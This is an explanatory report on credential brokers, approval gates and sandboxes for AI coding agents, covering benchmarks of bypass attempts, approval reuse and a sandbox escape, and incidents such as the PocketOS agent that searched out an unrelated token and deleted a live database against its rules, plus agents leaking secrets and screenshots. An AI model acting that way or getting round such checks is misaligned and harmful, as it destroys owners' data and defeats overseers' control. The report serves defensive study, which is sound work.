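Hartman's *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (2026) focuses more on how a broker should decide. It is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and is dated 29 March 2026 and expires on 30 September. A July draft by Sweeney shares its aim of keeping the underlying OAuth tokens from agents.

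Hartman divides the broker into two components. The policy decision point approves or refuses requests and never touches a credential. The credential delivery point can reach the vault but makes no decisions, and acts only on approvals that the decision point has signed. A deployment would go as follows:

1. The agent's software submits a signed form with its identity, the service, the operation, the resource, the time it needs and a reason.
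2. The decision point compares the form with the company's rules and with the agent's usual behaviour.
3. It approves low-risk requests automatically. Moderate-risk requests go to a person, who has five minutes to respond by default. Destructive ones need a person who also confirms their identity with a security key or similar device.
4. The delivery point receives the signed approval, fetches the cloud key and uses it to create a short-lived token for the approved operation.
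5. The agent uses the token to contact the hosting company directly. It can't renew the token, which DPoP binds to the agent's key.
6. A separate log records each stage. If the log isn't available, the broker issues nothing.

In this version the agent does hold a token, so the broker judges the request for the token but doesn't see the calls that follow. Hartman also describes two other arrangements:

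| Arrangement | What the agent holds | Main drawback | Hartman's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker makes the call | No credential for the service | Adds delay, and the broker must understand every service | Use for services that lack short-lived tokens or DPoP |
| The broker issues a short-lived token | A real token, for seconds or minutes | The service must support such tokens | Preferred |
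| The broker hands over the permanent key and cancels it later | The real key | The key stays valid if the cancellation fails | Last resort |

Only the first arrangement is brokered execution in the full sense. The preferred arrangement avoids sending all traffic through one component, but only the token's scope limits what the agent can do. If the hosting company offers only a "manage servers" scope, the first arrangement is much safer, because the broker can still block a deletion.

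Splitting the broker reduces what an intruder gains by compromising either half, but the decision point remains a serious weakness. An intruder who compromises it can't read the cloud key but can sign approvals, and the delivery point will issue a token for each one.

Hartman's draft forbids the automatic decision point from considering the agent's stated reason, which is meant only for later investigations, so a misled agent cannot argue its way past that check. But the draft also shows the reason to the people who approve moderate-risk requests, so the agent can still try to persuade them.

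### Jing's benchmark

Hartman's draft contains no measurements of how many harmful actions such checks stop. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (September 2026), independent researcher Qishuai Jing measured this for a related system. In that system, a planner drafts an action, and a gate applies fixed rules to allow it, refuse it or ask a person. An executor with higher privileges carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The executor runs commands on one computer instead of attaching keys to web requests, but like a broker, it acts for the planner using privileges the planner doesn't have.

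The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 normal tasks;
- 74 openly dangerous operations;
- 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules;
- 31 attempts to misuse an approval;
- 32 faults, such as a missing rules file.

Jing tested eight variants of the system, with more safeguards in the later ones. The main measure is the share of bypass attempts that succeeded. It leaves out five of the 122 because they couldn't have run on any system. It also counts a request for a person's approval as a success for the attacker, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent might approve its own request. The main results cover six variants:

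| Variant | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules applied to the text of each command | 100% | 43.6% |
| Structured requests only | 100% | 22.2% (only 18 attacks applied) |
| Full system | 100% | 30.8% |
| Full system, plus a check that approved files haven't changed | 100% | 30.8% |
| The same system inside an operating-system sandbox | 88.9% | 7.7% |

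A structured request names an operation from a fixed list and gives exact file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. The full system accepts both kinds of request.

Without checks, 115 of the 117 attacks succeeded. Simple rules stopped 64 of them, the rest of the system stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 more, leaving 9. The sandbox therefore accounts for the whole drop in the attack success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, and Jing warns against crediting that drop to the gate's design. The gate judges a description of an action, while the sandbox restricts what the running program can do. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises many agent-safety tools for a similar gap. These tools may inspect a command's inputs but can't control the other programs it starts.

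Even the final variant allowed 23.0% of the openly dangerous operations, again counting requests for approval as allowed. It also blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). The gate approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them. The gate's rules permitted changes in the agent's workspace and a temporary area, while the sandbox permitted them only in the session's working folder. A company could probably recover some of these tasks by making the two sets of permitted locations match.

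Jing also tried the simplest alternative, which was to tell a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models judged 150 of the cases, five times each. The table takes each model's majority answer:

| System | Bypass attempts allowed | Normal tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
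| Jing's system with the sandbox | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

When every run is counted separately, the models let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the bypass attempts. These figures count a model as letting an action through even when it asked for approval, as instructed. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of its calls and never refused outright. The results therefore don't measure how often the models ignored the instruction, but they do show that the instruction gives little protection if the agent can answer its own request for approval. The models gave the same answer to repeated runs of a case only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

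The 7.7% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave usable results, 5 took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, since the simulation had predicted a rate of 3.0% for those 66 and had not predicted success for any of the five that worked. One of the five was a genuine escape. The sandbox blocked writing outside the agent's folder on every disk, but it blocked deletion only on the disk that held the folder.

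A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and then off; 45 were blocked only when it was on, and none were blocked only when it was off. But Jing designed both the system and the benchmark, and tested them on a single Windows computer. The comparison between the system and the models is also rough, because the models judged a smaller sample of cases. Jing assumes that the attacker can't change the gate, its rules or the log, and doesn't test whether an agent could persuade a person to grant wider access.

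### What an approval has to cover

The benchmark exposed four faults in Jing's system that no design review had found. Two of them concerned approvals.

At first, an approval recorded what the agent intended to do but not the contents of the file it would run. If a developer approved a deployment script and the agent then edited it, the approval still matched the stated intention, so the executor ran a script nobody had approved. In live tests, 2 of 7 such changes led the system to delete a decoy file. Jing fixed this by having the gate record a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The executor recalculates the digest just before running the file. After the fix, none of the 7 changes worked. On the benchmark's approval cases, adding the executor's check raised the share of blocked attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%.

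Jing's system also sometimes let an agent reuse an approval. A developer who approves one restart of the test server hasn't approved later ones, which could be harmful if conditions have changed. The executor itself now marks each approval as used, so a failure elsewhere in the system can't leave it valid. The system blocked 77.8% of reuse attempts before this fix and all of them afterwards.

Even an exact match with the approved file may not be enough, because a deployment often reads other files that determine what it creates. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined 5,251 sets of changes to 20 public software projects. Of the 542 that altered a file the approved job would read, 296 left the approved file untouched, so a check on that file alone would have accepted them. In one demonstration, a change elsewhere in the project gave a deployed program permission to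 write to cloud storage, and the approval remained valid.

Hossen's solution is to tie the approval to every file the job reads. In the projects studied, this would have required a new approval for about one in ten sets of changes. Listing the files is the difficult part. When Hossen asked two coding agents to do it, they calculated the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records but chose up to five different sets of files for the same task. The checker should therefore calculate the digest itself and get the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads.

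### The argument for structural limits

The case for putting up with all this is that a broker's limits might hold for any agent, including one much more able than today's or one with harmful aims. For a single resource, such as the company's hosting account, the argument has four premises:

1. Every route to the resource passes through the broker, and no other usable credential is in reach.
2. Everything the rules permit, alone or in sequence, is acceptable.
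3. Approval cannot be won by words.
4. The planner cannot alter or take over the broker or its rules.

Therefore, the planner can do nothing unacceptable with that resource, whatever its ability or aim.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. By the first premise, everything the planner brings about in the hosting account happens through requests that the broker carries out. By the fourth, the broker applies the company's own rules. Each request goes through either because the rules permit it or because an approver agrees. The second premise covers what the rules permit, including the combined effect of several requests. The third covers approvals, as long as it means that the approver allows only acceptable actions, whatever the planner writes. It has to mean this because an approver's careless mistakes would break the argument even if the planner hadn't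 persuaded the approver of anything.

None of these steps depends on the planner's goals or capability. This makes the argument attractive, because a company can rely on it without understanding the model's goals. The difficulty is showing that its premises are true.

Published designs usually assume some of these premises. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) includes a proof sketch that an agent can't change a company's systems without passing the checks in the company's policy. It assumes that those systems accept changes only from the broker (the first premise) and that nobody has stolen the key that signs approvals (part of the fourth). The sketch doesn't establish that the policy permits only acceptable actions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) likewise concludes that a hijacked agent can use only the authority it received, which may still be enough to do harm.

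The first premise fails if the agent keeps a credential. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) notes that agents with standing credentials can bypass the checks. The premise also requires the company to know every way out of the sandbox, and even one product can have several. In Claude Tag, most requests go through Agent Proxy, which carries only web traffic and blocks any address its rules don't allow. Anthropic uses a separate proxy for requests to GitHub, and web searches run on its own servers, where Agent Proxy's rules don't apply. Each of these routes needs suitable limits.

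The second premise concerns the rules, which someone has to write. *AgentCap* tries to deal with sequences by checking what a session has already done before permitting another action. It refuses combinations that the developer has forbidden, but it can't recognise a harmful combination that nobody thought of. Since Jing's attackers couldn't alter the gate or persuade a person, most of the attacks that got past the gate did so because this premise failed and the rules permitted something they shouldn't have.

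The third premise requires more than showing the approver exactly what will happen. *SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol in which a user signs each use of a secret, and acknowledges that the protocol will carry out a dangerous action if the user approves an accurate description of it.

The fourth premise requires the broker to be out of the planner's reach. Zou and colleagues point out that many tools for governing agents run in the same process as the agent, where a fault in one can affect the other. Jin and colleagues run the broker separately, but their guarantees still depend on the broker, its rules, its secret store, its log and the operating system. CapSeal cannot protect against an attacker with full control of the machine.

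Whether each premise holds depends on the planner's ability, even though the inference from the premises does not. A more capable planner may find a credential that others missed, combine permitted actions in a new way, write a more persuasive request or discover a flaw in the broker. The phrase "whatever its ability" is justified only if the premises hold for planners of any ability, and a company can test them only against the models it has.

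## Stray credentials and harm done within the rules

A broker can work exactly as designed and still fail to protect the company's hosting account, even when there is no attacker. If the agent finds another usable credential, it can contact the hosting company directly, and the first premise of the argument for structural limits is false. The second premise is false if the broker's rules permit several requests that together cause harm.

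### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the commercial coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Much of the story comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. Some press reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, mostly retell that post. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of Railway, which hosted the database.

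According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes. A credential there didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live data. The agent's single call to Railway took nine seconds and deleted the live database along with the backups stored in the same volume.

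When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But Crane says the rules match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own, so the agent probably had them when it deleted the volume.

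Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that PocketOS's was the broadest kind. He conceded that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mishaps, partly supports both sides. It reports that Railway's scopes limited where a token worked but not which operations it allowed, so even the narrowest token that could change a live web domain could also delete live volumes.

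On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday, Crane reached Railway's chief executive, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Both men confirmed this to Leib (2026) for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway had kept separate off-site backups, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

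A broker at PocketOS wouldn't have prevented this if the old token had stayed in its file, because Railway's servers accepted a valid token from any caller. Railway had a similar gap. Its website gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume at once. Complete mediation failed at both companies because each had protected one route and left another open.

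### Other ways a credential comes within reach

In November, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. According to the assistant's own output, it had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The fix is to store the secrets where the agent can't read them.

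Approving a command can also leave a credential behind. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks to run a command, the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that the tool may then save the full command in a settings file in the project folder. If the command contained a database password, so does the file, and developers often publish the folder with the file inside. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets leaked this way in 1,994 public projects. It saw the same behaviour with recent models, so the fault lies in the software around the model. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved full commands by default.

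Users had reported the problem in August 2025, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), but the reports closed automatically after 60 days without activity. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said in November 2026 that the team was looking into ways to prevent it, and that developers should almost never publish these files. InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) reports that in 263 projects the agent or its automated workflow, rather than a person, had saved the secrets into the project's history.

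A sandbox may also contain a usable credential. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes research that the security company BeyondTrust published in September on an Amazon service that runs agents' code in a sandbox. Customers can give the sandbox a role, which is a set of permissions in their cloud account. When they did, flaws in Amazon's software library let an attacker reach the role's temporary credentials. Amazon released an incomplete fix in April and a second fix in July. The sandbox's isolation did not fail. The damage depended on what the customer had put inside the sandbox, so a narrow role, or none, would have limited the loss even before the first fix.

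### How many exposed credentials still work

The broadest figures come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools for detecting secrets, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, but it also tests whether many of the secrets still work. It found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. More than 64% of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

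Sonar, another company that sells security tools, quotes a much shorter time from Verizon's 2025 data breach report, a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public project. The two figures may be compatible if Verizon's median covers only secrets somebody eventually dealt with.

The secrets on the machine where an agent runs matter more than those in public code. An attack that spread through altered software packages in November 2025 gave GitGuardian a rare chance to study secrets stored on machines. The malware had collected secrets from 6,943 machines, 59% of them shared build servers. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than a hundred. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. GitGuardian considers these numbers underestimates, because the malware didn't search the folders where agents keep their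 memory.

GitGuardian has also tested secrets from two other sources, both closely connected with agents:

| Where GitGuardian found the secrets | Different secrets | Still working when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Machines hit by the November 2025 attack | 33,185 | At least 3,760 (11%) |
| Public configuration files for MCP tools | 24,008 | 2,117 (9%) |
| Public projects in the Claude Code leak | 31,088 | 5,343 (17%) |

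Most of the secrets an agent comes across are therefore useless, but the agent needs only one that works. If a machine holds ten different secrets and each has an 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. This assumes the secrets are independent, which isn't quite right, because an owner who replaces one tends to replace the others too. The estimate still suggests that a company should expect to find a working credential on an ordinary development machine.

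### Closing the other routes

To make the first premise true, a company would have to start by finding its old credentials, including those outside its code. GitGuardian reports that about 28% of incidents begin entirely outside code storage, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents. Private projects are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, probably because people take less care where they don't expect strangers to look. A search also can't prove that no credentials remain. In the Claude Code leak, two widely used scanners both missed 215 of the secrets that Apiiro found.

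The company would then have to revoke each credential at the service that accepts it. Deleting the file isn't enough, because the credential survives in the project's history and in other people's copies of the project. Revocation disables every copy at once, but it also stops any program that still relies on the credential, and often nobody remembers which programs do. This is probably one reason so many credentials from 2022 still work. Testing which ones are valid helps set priorities, but GitGuardian found that a company that deals only with secrets it can confirm automatically would miss 46% of the critical ones.

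Since no search is complete, the company also needs to make any credential it has missed useless to the agent. The best way is for the hosting company to refuse every caller except the broker. It could bind each token to a key that only the broker holds, as DPoP does, or accept requests only from the broker's network address. With either check, the stray token the agent found at PocketOS would have failed. But a customer can't add such a check to a service that doesn't offer one.

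If the service accepts any caller, the company can put the agent in a sandbox and block its direct connections to the hosting company. The agent can then read the stray token but can't use it. This works with any service, but only for agents inside the sandbox. It wouldn't stop an agent that a developer launches on a laptop outside the sandbox, or a stranger who finds the token in public code.

Both methods disrupt legitimate work. Developers' scripts stop working until someone rewrites them to use the broker, and staff need a way to reach the servers when the broker is down. That emergency route needs its own powerful credential, which the company has to store where no agent can read it.

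### Two harmless permissions that combine

Even if the company has done all this and every request passes through the broker, the second premise can still fail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions someone has authorised. A list of permitted actions has a similar weakness, because it may not cover the combined effects of those actions.

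The broker might let the coding agent read the company's private files, which it needs to understand the program, and edit the public help page, whose instructions change when the program does. Neither permission alone is enough for a leak, because the agent needs both access to private information and a way to publish it. With both permissions, it can copy the customer list onto the help page. The broker receives one permitted read request and one permitted edit request, perhaps an hour apart, and can't detect the leak unless it has a record of where the text of the edit came from.

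Whoever writes the rules would have to look for such combinations in advance, and there are too many. An agent with 30 permissions has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The effect of each combination may also depend on what the files contain. At PocketOS, the agent could read project files and send requests over the internet, which seem like ordinary permissions for a coding agent. Together they let it delete the live database, because one of the files held the token.

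PixelLeak, a leak named by the security company Glow Labs, shows how often individually harmless permissions combine to cause harm without an attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that developers had asked their agents to show that a change to a program's interface worked. GitHub lets people attach images to a proposed change only through a browser, but the agents worked from the command line, so some put the screenshots in public projects, where reviewers and everyone else could see them. Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including customers' billing records and unreleased features.

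The agents' developers had good reasons to give them access to the internal screens and to an account that could publish. In 93% of cases, the images were in projects under employees' own usernames, so a company that watched only its official account might never have noticed. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents had saved the procedure as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. When Glow Labs repeated the task with Claude Opus 5, the agent reasoned that it had to host the images elsewhere and created a public project for them. Glow Labs recommends that security teams, not individual developers, control how agents are configured. A private place to put screenshots would also remove the reason for publishing them.

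### Meta's Rule of Two

One response is to forbid the dangerous combinations as a class. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule extends an earlier warning by Simon Willison about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs A to mislead the agent, B to reach something valuable and C to do harm with it, so removing any one of them stops the attack. An agent that needs all three must work under the supervision of a person or another reliable check.

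The coding agent has all three, because it reads strangers' bug reports, works on private code and deploys programs. The company could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | How the agent would work | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only reports written by employees | Someone has to check or rewrite customers' reports |
| B | It works in a test environment without private code or data | It can fix only the bugs that appear there |
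| C | It prepares the fix, and a person approves anything that leaves the sandbox | The work waits for a reviewer, who may approve without reading |

Meta chooses the first option for its example of an internal coding agent, which filters what it reads by author. An agent can also switch from one pair to another partway through a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens private files.

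The rule is easy to apply, since a developer can check three properties much faster than 435 pairs. Meta gives no measurements of how well it works. The rule deals only with prompt injection, and Meta says that following it doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. Neither the PocketOS agent nor the PixelLeak agents appear to have read anything hostile, so they could have satisfied the rule with B and C alone and done the same harm.

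### Permissions fitted to each task

A second response is to give the agent only the permissions that the current job requires. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems for this. Progent gives developers a small language for writing rules about the tools an agent may use. MiniScope works out how permissions relate to one another, such as which ones include others, and limits the agent to the fewest it needs. This adds little running time.

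In the help page example, the agent would have access to private files while it fixed the bug. A separate job that could edit the page but not read the files would update the instructions. As long as the second job starts with a fresh conversation, neither job can leak the customer list.

Permissions can also change with the state of the work. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent had been told about the freeze but could still write to the database. If the freeze had removed that permission, the deletion would have failed.

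The drawback is that someone has to decide what each job needs. If a person writes the rules, every new kind of job takes extra work. If a model writes them from the user's request, it may misread the request or grant excessive permissions to avoid complaints. Permissions can also turn out to be too narrow partway through a job, as token scopes can. Some jobs, such as writing public instructions for a program whose code is private, need two permissions that are dangerous together.

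Permission systems still let the planner see the raw contents of every file it may read. In PlanTwin, a system by Yu and colleagues, software on the user's machine instead gives the planner a simplified description of the files and limits how much detail it can learn over a session. On 60 tasks with four planners, none of the sensitive items reached the planner, and utility fell by less than 2.2%. The planner therefore can't copy a customer list into a public page, but it could still ask the local software, which works with the real files, to publish the whole file. That software therefore has to check each step before carrying it out. Yu and colleagues designed PlanTwin mainly to keep data from a curious cloud provider and didn't set out to test it against a planner that tries to publish things.

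### Mandatory access control for agents

In mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that programs and their users can't change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) applies this to agents with a system called SEAgent. It labels each agent, tool and database, then records how information moves among them as the agents work. A rule can describe a whole path, for example from a private file through any number of agents to a public page. When a request would complete that path, SEAgent can block it, ask the user or let it through. Its labels resemble the information-flow labels in CaMeL and SPA, but SEAgent doesn't require the planner to write the whole plan in advance.

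No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two attack benchmarks, including AgentDojo. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection, while IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool, completed up to 34% fewer. In tests with several cooperating agents, SEAgent raised the share of achieved goals by up to 10.7%. These utility figures are much better than CaMeL's or SPA's, but they aren't directly comparable because the tests used different tasks.

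Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's request, even if the agent's permissions allow it. By this definition, the deletion at PocketOS was clearly an escalation. PixelLeak is harder to classify. The developers had asked for screenshots, and the agents had no private way to attach them from the command line, so publishing them might count as necessary. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that people usually don't know the smallest set in advance, which is why SEAgent enforces rules about paths instead of trying to calculate it.

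They also assume that an agent oversteps its task only when hostile input prompts it to, so the 0% figure doesn't cover agents that act like the one at PocketOS. The mechanism might still stop some of them, because a rule against moving private data to a public page applies whatever the agent's reason. But it would need accurate labels, and a coding agent's most important tool, the command line, can read a private file, contact a public site or do both in one step. To catch the leak, an administrator would have to label the command line as dangerous, which would interrupt most of the agent's work.

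### Limits on amounts and changes that can be undone

Since no set of rules will catch every harmful combination, a company can also limit how much harm a permitted action does, most simply by capping amounts. If the broker allows at most ten refunds a day, of up to $50 each, a misled agent can lose the company no more than $500 a day, whichever customers it chooses. The broker has to keep the running total, as with any shared budget.

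Caps work best where the harm grows steadily with the number of actions. A limit of twenty uploads a week would have contained most of the leak at the software vendor, but it would not have prevented the upload of one screenshot showing a customer's billing records. A cap would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent made only one call. A cap low enough to give much protection also stops the agent on busy days.

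For deletions, delay is more useful. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed the older route to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel it. It also delays the deletion of backups. Railway's website already let customers collect changes to a project and compare them with the current version before any took effect. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. With a delay, someone only has to notice the mistake within two days, rather than make the right decision beforehand.

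The delay means Railway has to store data that customers wanted to remove, and a company that must erase someone's personal details promptly may not be able to wait. Shortening the delay or permanently erasing deleted items must also require a credential the agent doesn't have. And the delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but if an agent deleted an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year, a 48-hour window would close long before anyone noticed.

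Delay doesn't help once information is public. Glow Labs found one company's billing screenshots still online when it contacted the company, and anyone might have copied them by then. Emails and payments to strangers are also hard to take back. The broker can hold such actions, but then someone or something has to decide whether to release them.

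## Approvers that can be persuaded or deceived

Suppose the broker holds the coding agent's request to delete a server until an approver decides. The third premise of the argument for structural limits is that the planner can't talk the approver into agreeing. This premise fails if the approver is gullible or careless. A company can use a fixed rule, a person or another model as the approver.

### Fixed rules

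A rule such as "never delete a live server" produces the same decision however the agent words its request, because the decision doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. The third premise is true for the requests the rule covers. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee exceptions and new operations. If an intruder has taken over a live server and the company urgently needs to delete it, the rule blocks the deletion. If the hosting company later adds an operation that erases a server's disk, the rule may not cover it.

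People also write poor rules when they are tired of prompts. Claude Code users can write "allow" rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by June. Anthropic puts the share that allow any command at 5%, and the share with rules that are nearly as broad at another 43%. An agent can't persuade or deceive a rule like that, but the rule already allows nearly any command the agent might run.

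### People and approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and only 3% of the permission prompts, which suggests that they look harder at some requests than at others. Plans also give people more to disagree about, which probably explains some of the gap.

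Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, its automatic approver:

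| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the 800, the 6 and the totals for blocked commands, and the other numbers can be calculated from them. A company that blocked every command either approver refused would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

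The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each extra prompt therefore makes later ones less useful, including those for dangerous commands.

The study probably understates how well people can do at their best. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But most developers aren't at their best all day, and the agent in this study didn't even try to persuade anyone.

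Data from real use shows a similar difference. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

There is less evidence on what happens when an agent does argue its case. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study did not measure requests for access, and a developer asked to deploy a program can check the facts in ways that someone deciding whether to donate often can't. The result therefore doesn't show how often developers would give in,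 but it makes it unwise to assume that they wouldn't.

Anthropic has tested persuasion in simulated influence campaigns on social media. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. But other copies of Claude played the people it was trying to influence, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive about the model's effect on real people.

### How auto mode decides

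Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with decisions by a model. It has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August. The March article describes the procedure:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later.
2. Other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to start another agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned.
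3. The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it has no objection, the action runs.
4. If it does object, it considers the same material again, this time with step-by-step reasoning. The second answer decides.
5. A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

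The standard rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and searching for usable tokens. The last of these is roughly what the agent did at PocketOS. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | First answer only | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
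| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look reduces wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. A company could use the first answer alone and accept the interruptions, but users who find an approver annoying may switch it off.

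The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure here and also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without mentioning overwriting the project's history. Opus 5 made much the same mistake in the simulated audit where it deleted 120 jobs.

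Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. So the wording of a text can lead an approver to make a mistake even when the agent didn't write that text.

### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests to manage servers and related systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the target, the extent of the change or the risk vague. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped.

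This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of actions. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Ji and colleagues built every request around how far a vague instruction extends, which is what the classifier is worst at judging.

They also counted actions that the classifier never received. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. The gap was largest for requests to clean up old files and resources, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped. Unchecked edits matter most when a project's files control real systems, because editing such a file can have the same effect as running a command. A company can close this gap by sending edits to those files to an approver.

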